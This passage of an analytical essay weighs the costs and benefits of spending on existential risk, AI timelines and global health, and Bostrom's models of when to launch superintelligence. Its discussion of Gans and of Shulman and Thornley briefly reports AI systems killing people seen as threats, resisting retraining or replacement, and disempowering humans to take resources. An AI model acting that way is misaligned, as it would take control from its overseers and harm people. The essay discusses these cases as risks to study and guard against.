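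Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also discount later benefits, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years roughly halves the total, to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so counting only them leaves $517 billion, and the package still passes the cost-benefit test.

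The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 points if only living Americans count. That is 3 to 4% of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. But 0.5 points is over a quarter of the estimated risk, which is a lot to expect from one package.

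About 94% of the money would go to biosecurity, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. Shulman and Thornley can defend most of that spending without mentioning extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the risk is around 1% a year. Cutting the risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the biosecurity measures cost about $30 billion. This is the most secure part of their case because it relies on how often such pandemics have already happened, but it doesn't support spending on AI.

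### Ord's objections

Ord doubted that the calculation would persuade many governments. Commenting on an online version of Shulman and Thornley's chapter, he noted that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about a fifth as much, so the package would be worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain. A package with benefits of 20 times its cost in the United States would therefore fail the test in Britain. He added that in the United States, a package can pass on average while its weaker parts fail, and agencies usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates.

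Shulman and Thornley replied that countries could share the cost, and that with less conservative assumptions each measure would plausibly pass the cost-benefit test on its own. They also said that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. Readers who suspect that selection has inflated the published risk estimates won't accept that those estimates are unbiased.

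Ord had a different objection to treating extinction as just a very large number of deaths. He argued that many moral views find it especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Someone who admires Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations might dread breaking a chain of 10,000 generations, whatever they think about the value of creating extra people. Ord also thinks that elected governments may act on citizens' ideals as well as their interests, and may lead public opinion, as some did in ending slavery.

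Shulman and Thornley agree that such reasons exist and needn't lead to extreme demands on the present generation. But they reply that a government can't work out from these reasons how much spending $1 billion must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. They would count ideals in the calculation by what citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American would give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The amount people would pay may also change. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50% did so when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

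This reply gives governments a usable procedure, but it makes the value of preventing extinction depend on public opinion, and Ord could fairly answer that the public might undervalue it. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that a decade of American spending on asteroid defence, generously put at $3 billion, lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of only $0.75 million per American life. She suggests that the public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Other countries also benefit when America deflects an asteroid, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others, and the same is true of AI safety. Low spending could come from any of these causes, so it isn't good evidence that people care less about extinction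 than Ord does.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a much larger figure for AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of those it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, largely to avoid the disease. He argues that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile if advanced AI carries a similar or greater risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000.

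But the comparison is limited, because people who stayed at home in 2020 got immediate protection from a disease that was already killing people around them. Jones also acknowledges that nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

His model asks how much a person who ignores future generations should spend. The best amount satisfies this condition:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

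Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so the left-hand side is the ratio of that spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the average American's $56,000. Jones's rough case uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

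A fuller answer depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. His baseline assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article based on an interview with Jones, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the simulations, recommended spending was zero because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. That share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't an estimate of the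 chance that spending would be pointless.

In Jones's model, the recommended government spending falls from its baseline level to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.03% by 2050. With that estimate, the recommended spending would also be zero.

### The baseline costs more than it saves

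The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with the value of life that Jones starts from. Over ten years, the spending comes to about $134,000 for each American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the spending.

The mistake seems to be a units error, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts ten years of spending as if it cost people one year's income. With that corrected, the baseline would justify no spending, because even the first dollar, which does the most good in Jones's formula, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1% average is probably far too high as well.

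A smaller version of the rough case still holds. Lashkari's conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, give it as 0.01 × $100,000, with two question marks beside the 0.01. That is a one-time $1,000 per American, or about $340 billion in total, which is close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package and still far above what governments spend on AI safety.

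### Borrowed risks and assumed effects

Both calculations use risk estimates from the debate they are meant to inform. Shulman and Thornley use those of Ord, one of the best-known advocates of work on existential risk. Jones cites AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, in which the median answers were 5% or 10%, but uses 1% to be conservative. Neither calculation provides independent support for these sources, though Jones's 1% allows for a good deal of exaggeration in the survey answers.

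The superforecasters' estimates make the test harder to pass. The superforecasters gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 1.2% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. An average person's chance of dying this way in a decade could then be as low as 0.12%, compared with Shulman and Thornley's 1%. At 0.12%, their package would have to remove nearly 30% of the danger to pass, instead of about 3%. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, it would have to remove about 11%.

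Neither paper measures what the money would achieve. In Jones's formula, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume the same sum would lower it by 0.1 points, about 22 times as much. Part of the difference is reasonable, since Shulman and Thornley start from a higher risk and describe particular projects. Jones's formula covers spending on the scale of the whole economy, and the first few billion dollars might do much more good than it implies. But no experiment or past programme shows which estimate is closer for AI.

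Jones's formula also assumes that spending can only lower the risk. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The reader pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. That fear would be reasonable if a government simply tried to spend Jones's 1% of GDP.

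### Gans on slowing AI down

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper discussed at a conference, objects that money isn't the real obstacle. He thinks the only known way to lower the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that nobody will do so because AI is worth too much. He describes the usual story as one in which a superintelligent system kills people because it believes they threaten its existence. But he argues that people have little reason to threaten something so valuable to them, so the system would have little reason to kill them. He is more worried about malicious people using AI before it becomes superintelligent.

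His claim about slowing AI down overstates a real problem. Research on how to control AI systems needn't delay them, but Lashkari observes that most proposals in a leading overview of the risks would affect how companies develop AI. Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless and treats safety as separate spending. If safety requires delay, the downsides also include having to wait for medicines and economic growth.

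Gans's argument gives some reason to doubt one route to extinction, but only a much more general argument could bring Jones's 1% down to the point where spending isn't worthwhile. Companies retrain and replace valuable AI systems all the time, and Shulman and Thornley think a powerful system would have reason to resist this. Some accounts of catastrophe also don't depend on fear. For example, an AI system could disempower people to get resources they were using.

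### From the government's test to a donor's choice

If Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life, enough for a donor to save about 18 people from malaria. If it lowers the risk by a more optimistic 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 a life, still more than three times that of malaria prevention. So even if every figure in the calculation is right, the package saves fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell's charities.

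The test matters more to a donor who hopes to influence public spending. Shulman and Thornley argue that few people campaign against global catastrophes because each campaigner bears much of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Suppose a donor could pay $10 million for a campaign to get the whole package through Congress. Saving five million lives through malaria charities would cost about $22.5 billion, so the campaign would save as many lives per dollar if it raised the package's chance of passing by about 1 in 2,250. The $400 billion in taxes would have done some good elsewhere, but at $10 million a life it would have saved only 40,000 people, which hardly changes the comparison.

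Nobody knows whether $10 million can buy that much influence. Ord thinks that cost-benefit arguments persuade civil servants but bore or even repel many voters and politicians. Public support may not be enough either. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, yet the government spends about a tenth of what the value it places on a life would justify on such defence. Donors who see a realistic way to change policy can use Shulman and Thornley's figures to estimate what success would be worth. Donors who would fund the research or monitoring themselves should compare its cost per life saved with that of malaria prevention, regardless of how much more the government is willing to pay.

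## Saving lives now when a catastrophe may be near

Saving a child from malaria costs about $4,500, and in the comparison with existential risk so far, each saved child has mostly counted as one life. But a child who survives malaria gains fewer years of life on average if everyone may die soon. The reduction depends on both how likely the catastrophe is and when it would happen, and it is fairly small under most forecasts by people in the field.

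### Expected years under a dated risk

Take a child who would live another 60 years if no catastrophe happened. Suppose that the Summit's median risk of 25% before 2100 is all extinction, which makes the danger to the child look larger than it is, and that it is the same every year. Much of the risk then falls when the child is old or already dead, and the child can expect about 53.5 more years. If the whole 25% falls in year ten, the figure is lower:

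expected years = 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5

If extinction in five years is certain, the child gets 5 years.

| Forecast | Expected years | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 60 | $75 |
| 25% by 2100, spread evenly | 53.5 | $84 |
| 25%, all in year ten | 47.5 | $95 |
| 50%, all in year ten | 35 | $129 |
| 99%, all in year ten | 10.5 | $429 |
| Certain extinction in year five | 5 | $900 |

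A donor who expects a 25% chance of extinction in year ten should therefore value saving the child at about four-fifths of the usual amount. This has the same effect as raising the cost of saving a life from $4,500 to about $5,700. Estimates of what $1 billion of safety work can achieve differ by a factor of more than 80, so this adjustment will rarely change which cause a donor chooses.

Saving lives now loses most of its value only if extinction is almost certain and close. A 60% chance of extinction in year ten would halve the value, and a 98% chance in year five would remove nine-tenths of it. Nate Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, is close to the fourth row of the table. The professor in Paul Bloom's story fits the 99% row. Hardly anyone else in the surveys or interviews holds a view that would make malaria prevention a poor way to help people alive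 today.

Near-certainty also weakens the case for spending the money on prevention. If extinction in five years is certain, no safety programme can stop it, and a donor can only improve the years that are left. The figures also measure only years of life. Parents whose child lives five more years might reasonably say that the donation did more than a twelfth of the usual good.

### Programmes that pay off late

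Bed nets and malaria medicine prevent deaths within a year or two of the donation. Schooling and policies for economic growth take much longer to produce benefits, and so does deworming, which gives children cheap pills against parasitic worms in the hope that they will earn more as adults.

The chance of extinction explains only a small part of the difference. If a programme raises a child's income from year 15 to year 55, a 25% chance of extinction in year ten removes 25% of the programme's value, compared with 21% of the value of saving the child's life.

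The larger loss comes from the possibility that AI goes well. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to the extremely rapid economic growth that could follow if AI increasingly took over industry. Anyone who expects that within ten years should be much less excited about slowly improving people's economic position, because a small rise in earnings matters little to people who will soon be rich anyway.

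As an invented example, suppose that in year ten AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of making even the poorest people rich, and a 25% chance of changing little in poor countries. The income programme then keeps about a quarter of its value. The child saved from malaria still has at least 47.5 expected years, and many of those years would be better if AI ended poverty.

GiveWell discounts future earnings by 4% a year, so later income counts for less. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, another forum post, argues for a higher rate because transformative AI (TAI) may arrive. Raising the rate to 7% cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by about 45%. Raising it to 5%, which reflects the later dates AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' surveys, cuts it by 19%.

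One reader of the post thought this went too far, because transformative AI could exist for years before it made much difference in the poorest countries. For programmes that save lives, the reader would discount only for extinction or global catastrophe, since a saved child might live longer and better if AI goes well. This seems right, so applying a single "AI discount" to all of global health would be a mistake.

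### Global health funding under short timelines

For some donors, short timelines are a reason to give sooner. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes the position of a biologist in their 30s who has pledged to donate but has neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to work on AI safety. The biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need the help much by then if it goes wonderfully, so both outcomes favour giving to global health now.

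That is a good argument against saving donations for 2040, at least for someone who thinks one of those two outcomes is likely. It is weaker if AI has less effect than expected, or if it enriches some countries and leaves others behind, because the money would still do good in 2040 and might have grown a lot by then. It also isn't a reason to give to global health rather than AI safety. A donor can pay for safety research without having the skills to do it.

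Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives reasons to take the uneven outcome seriously. AI could speed up research on neglected tropical diseases, which account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. But drug companies will still concentrate on profitable diseases unless someone pays them to work on others, and new treatments still need clinics, trained staff and supply chains. Automation could also eliminate the low-wage manufacturing jobs that have most reliably made countries richer, and AI surveillance could help bad governments stay in power.

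If AI turns out that way, children in poor countries will still need mosquito nets in 2040, and rising incomes won't have made deworming pointless. Rethink Priorities concludes that traditional health and development programmes remain important, but its report covers how AI might affect poor countries, not how likely AI is to kill everyone.

Large funders have only begun to adjust. In 2026, Coefficient Giving issued a *Request for Proposals* offering $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and wellbeing in a world that AI has transformed. The funder acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth doesn't focus on that possibility. It suggests research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, for example by changing the weight of health relative to income, or by moving money away from problems that AI may soon help to solve. The call doesn't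 cover catastrophes, which fall under another Coefficient Giving fund.

Some projects with distant benefits become more attractive if advanced AI arrives soon. If AI produces decades of medical discoveries in a few years, the delay in getting treatments to patients will come from clinical trials, regulators and distribution. Coefficient Giving points out that trial sites and regulatory agencies in poor countries take a long time to build, so the work has to start before the treatments exist. How soon a project pays off is therefore only a rough guide to its value, which also depends on whether AI would make the project unnecessary or need it to deliver benefits.

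In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) makes a similar point about animal welfare. He funds work on alternatives to meat and sees at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will arrive in the next one to six years. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation could become the main obstacle, so work on regulation looks better now. He compares grantmakers' lack of preparation to that of global health funders before the 2024 American election. They knew Trump had about an even chance of winning but mostly failed to plan for the cuts to foreign aid that followed.

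One of Conrad's readers found it odd that someone could come to expect AGI so soon without reconsidering whether to work on AI. Conrad agreed, and said he had been thinking about it for months. But he expected few grantmakers to switch, partly because they know their own fields better and AI funders could hire people who had already spent years in AI organisations. That is a good reason for a particular person to stay in a job, but a donor without such expertise can learn little from it about where to give.

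A large funder takes a risk if it supports only projects with quick results. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* gives the example of research on wild animal welfare. Steeply discounting future benefits because of AI might make a quicker project, such as stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, look better. But if all the money moved, the research field could disappear, which would be a serious loss even if there were only a 10% chance that its work would still matter over the next twenty years. A small grant can keep the field going.

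The quickest programmes have hardly changed. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, writes in a personal capacity that AGI timelines don't matter to the daily work of making distributions more efficient. GiveWell has also made its largest grant ever, which is for nets. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that $57.9 million came from GiveWell's Top Charities Fund and about $218 million from its other funds and Coefficient Giving.

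### If AI lengthens lives

The figure of 60 years for the child is based on ordinary medicine. If advanced AI can slow or reverse ageing, people still alive when it arrives may live far longer, so keeping them alive until then becomes more valuable. *How much should we value life?* gives an extreme example, counting a 10% chance of living 100,000 years as 10,000 expected years.

Nobody has good evidence for figures like these, but much smaller ones would matter. The child in the earlier example, who faces a 25% chance of extinction in year ten, loses 12.5 expected years. If the child also has a chance of just under 1% of living 1,400 years beyond that date, the gain cancels the loss. If that chance is 10%, the child's expected life is about 180 years, three times what it would have been without AI.

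Very long lives would also change whose death it is best to prevent. Under ordinary medicine, saving a child usually gains many more years than saving a 70-year-old. If both would live another 1,400 years after a breakthrough in year ten, their age difference hardly matters, and the priority is to save people who would otherwise die before the breakthrough. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* speculates about measures that might then make sense, such as HIV drugs that cost too much over a lifetime but would be worth buying for a year, or cheaper bed nets that wear out sooner.

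This argument is currently a poor guide to spending, because it holds only if the breakthrough comes soon and the people a charity keeps alive can get the treatment. A child in northern Nigeria may wait much longer for it than a pensioner in California.

The prospect of longer lives does little to settle the choice between malaria prevention and AI safety. If successful AI gave everyone 1,400 years, people saved from extinction would gain those years, as would children saved from malaria. An average person alive today has about 40 years left, so the value of saving each life from extinction would rise about 35 times, compared with about 23 times for a child with 60 years left. That favours AI safety by a further factor of only one and a half. Longer lives matter much more to whether AI should arrive sooner or later.

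### Bostrom's surgery argument

That question goes back to *Astronomical Waste*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die within a century or so if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette.

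His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

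(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 expected years of remaining life. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the threshold would be 33%. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount later years at 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and an expected 40 years about 18, which lowers the threshold to about 44%.

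Jones reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much larger total risk. People who are already comfortable may well risk their lives for many more years of life, though they have little reason to do so for more income. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about expected years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death for a chance to live 80 more years.

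This is consistent with Jones's later work on how much to spend on safety, because a technology can be worth its risks even if those risks are also worth reducing.

### How long to wait

In his other models, Bostrom considers how long to delay launching superintelligence while researchers make it safer, since launching it today and giving it up for ever are not the only options. Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die during the wait who would have lived to benefit from an earlier launch.

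Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so only a little over 1% die because of the delay. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

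These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first with no discounting and then with a 3% discount rate:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None / none | None / none | None / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
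| 50% | 7 months / 7.5 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but still useful. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast and often pointless if it is very slow. With a 50% risk and no progress, launching immediately is optimal in the model without discounting, but never launching is optimal in the model with discounting.

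Bostrom then allows for the possibility that life after the launch might be better as well as longer, which generally favours launching sooner. He also allows that people may value an extra year less when they already have centuries ahead of them, which favours waiting. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. With both additions and a 3% discount rate, a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year gives a delay of 8.4 years, by which time the risk is about 21%.

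The models overstate the harm of short delays. They use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk of dying now and a much higher one later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 points, and deaths during that year offset only about half a point of that gain at the actual death rate. The best delay would then be several years rather than eight months.

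Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built AGI, when researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. Whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause before deploying the AGI is 1.3 years. In several scenarios where AGI is still years away, the best course is to build it sooner and then pause.

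When developers can run safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results rather than being fixed in advance. Developers should launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This plan helps only if they are willing to act on bad results.

The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone living in misery has less to lose, so both have reason to prefer an earlier launch than a healthy 20-year-old would. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, therefore favours a shorter delay. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that living past about 70 adds little, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that old age would be very different if medicine could restore people's health.

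### What Bostrom does and doesn't recommend

Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He writes that it "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can choose the date of superintelligence, and attempts to delay it could go wrong. An early pause that achieved nothing might make people unwilling to pause later. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

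He doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. They count against badly designed pauses more than against delay itself. He thinks the least troublesome kind of delay is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that no developer seems to be more than a few months ahead.

In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon. The copy posted on a forum uses "plausible" instead. This more cautious wording fits the models better, because their results depend on how risky AI is and whether it can extend lives.

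### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but found the paper dangerous. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) complains that it ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to accept a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people very long lives, though Bostrom's defenders could say that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

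Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, raised a related problem in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he had considered family ties, and that they could favor either delay or speed. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. On consent, he said that working out what would be good for people doesn't settle who should decide, just as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still make the final choice.

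In his answer about the world not ending, he concedes a lot. Someone who counts only existing people can still give weight to those people's hopes for humanity after they die. If most people have such hopes, extinction harms them in a way the models leave out, so the acceptable risk is lower even on this person-affecting view.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of people killed. In his simplest model, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest another 1,400 years of life then scores the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the second launch is even worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to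 rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also thought there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery with equal chances for everybody still produces very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself.

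These are fair answers about the 97% figure, but the critic was also worried about the later models, and much of the objection still holds for those. Several of them imply that we should launch while the risk is still around 20%. By the footnote's reasoning, that is as bad for present people as a launch certain to kill 1.6 billion of them. The difference between killing and allowing progress is also less clear for whoever decides to switch the system on.

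Another reader thought the reasoning would have been disastrous if earlier generations had followed it. They too faced certain death, and could have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The danger grows if each generation repeats the gamble. A society that accepts a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress has a 63% chance of destroying itself within a century. Bostrom's models don't justify repeated gambles, because they involve a single launch, after which the danger from AI is over. But by their logic, each generation may still put its own survival ahead of everyone who might come later.

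Häggström finds it most striking that the paper leaves out those later people. Bostrom's earlier case for accepting a delay of millions of years depended on counting them, and counting only present people reduces the acceptable delay to a few years or decades. Häggström also suspects a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He writes that if critics call the recommendations reckless, Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one point of view.

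Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible outlook, and that examining the parts one at a time is useful. This is ordinary practice in philosophy, and several readers defended it. Others do draw the practical conclusion, as *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* does. MacAskill warned in 2022 that arguing for AI safety only from the interests of present people could produce accelerationists, who want to build AI faster.

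### Safety research, faster AI or bed nets

Concern for people alive today can support delaying AI or speeding it up, depending on how much a delay would reduce the risk. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* invites readers to weigh the deaths during a one-day delay against the reduction in risk. If successful AI would end all deaths immediately, a day's delay would mean up to 170,000 more deaths. The delay would save as many lives, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.002 percentage points. For a year's delay, the break-even reduction is about three-quarters of a percentage point. The break-even reduction would be smaller if AI took years to cure ageing or if the cures reached only some countries.

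Much safety research doesn't slow AI down, so a donor doesn't have to choose between safety and speed. Under Bostrom's assumptions, lowering the risk by one percentage point without delaying AI would add 14 years to the expected life of every person alive. Even someone who accepts his argument for an early launch therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research first.

The table compares ways of spending $1 billion, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now. It assumes a 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

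| Use of $1 billion | Assumption | Lives saved, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | $4,500 per life | 222,000 |
| AI safety, optimistic | Removes 0.33% of the risk | 2.7 million |
| AI safety, pessimistic | Removes 0.004% of the risk | 33,000 |
| Faster AI | Brings the end of all other deaths one day closer | 153,000, before any loss of safety |

Lifland makes the optimistic assumption about AI safety, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the pessimistic one about pandemics. Malaria prevention falls between the two, even after its figure is discounted by a fifth for a possible catastrophe in year ten.

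Even ignoring AI's risks, spending $1 billion to speed up AI would do less good than spending it on malaria prevention, unless it brought the breakthrough forward by more than about a day and a half. Companies already spend far more than $1 billion to build AI quickly because they expect to profit from it, so a donation would probably change little.

Going faster also leaves less time for safety research. If that research removes a tenth of a 10% risk each year, losing one day of it adds about 225,000 expected deaths, more than the 153,000 that the earlier breakthrough would prevent. At a 5% risk, losing the day adds only about 112,000 expected deaths and the breakthrough prevents about 161,000, so going faster saves lives on balance. The two effects are equal at a risk of about 7%, between the 5% and 10% that AI researchers typically give.

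## Whether the case still needs future generations

Someone who counts only people alive today can have good reason to work on existential risk, but only if the risk is high, fairly near and cheap enough to reduce. Counting future people makes these conditions easier to meet. How much easier depends on whether the danger ever ends, because preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure a long future if the next one kills everyone.

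### How often the two views disagree

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander had to invent a choice on which the two views would disagree. A donor can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive now. A longtermist would prefer to prevent the war, because that also protects everyone who might be born later. But Alexander admitted that hardly anyone can save a billion people from poverty for certain.

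In 2022, MacAskill wasn't sure that the two views agreed even then, and thought any agreement would be "very fragile". If AI progress slowed, for example, people who had joined because they feared dying would have little reason to stay, while a longtermist would look for the next most useful thing to do. He compared this to telling people to eat less meat for their health, which can lead them to replace beef with chicken. AI progress hasn't slowed since, so nobody has found out whether the people who joined out of fear would leave.

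He was also worried about a future in which AI does what its makers want and they use it to make bad values permanent. Nobody would have to die early in that future, and many people alive today might benefit, but MacAskill thinks a large part of the future's expected value is at stake. Respondents to the 2026 Summit survey seem to share some of this concern, since they wanted more money for "better futures" and for preventing a human takeover. Only some of that spending needs future generations to justify it, because people alive today would also suffer under a permanent dictatorship.

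His third worry was that people who hear how much aligned AI could benefit them personally may become accelerationists, and Bostrom's 2026 paper makes that plausible. One of Alexander's readers imagined an AI that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone if it is switched on now, but would be a thousand times safer after a century. A longtermist would wait, while someone who counts only people alive today would switch it on now, because those people would all be dead before the safer version was ready.

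Another reader thought MacAskill was wrong to argue for longtermism before AI risk. The reader argued that people will work on AI risk only if they accept the arguments about AI, so asking them to accept longtermism first only adds an obstacle. The reader also doubted that many people believe AI could soon kill everyone but choose another problem because they don't value future people.

Lifland estimated that work on existential risk and work on global health are roughly equally cost-effective if only present lives count, so he concluded that a strong priority for existential risk may require caring about future people. Todd agreed, and suggested that making it the top priority probably depends on valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Lifland also thought it somewhat dishonest to recruit people with an argument about their own deaths if the recruiters'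 own reasons depend on the future. Alexander replied that he relies on a simpler feeling, that human extinction would be extra bad even compared with many billions of deaths. That feeling already gives some weight to what comes after the present generation. Todd similarly said that most people care about future generations to some extent without being strong longtermists.

### The last 1%

The two views differ most clearly on Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only present lives count, but far worse to a longtermist. Thorstad writes in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a 2023 blog post, that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after the smaller war. Some philosophers add that extinction would be bad for reasons that don't depend on how many people are never born, because it would leave every human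 project unfinished and end all art, science and culture.

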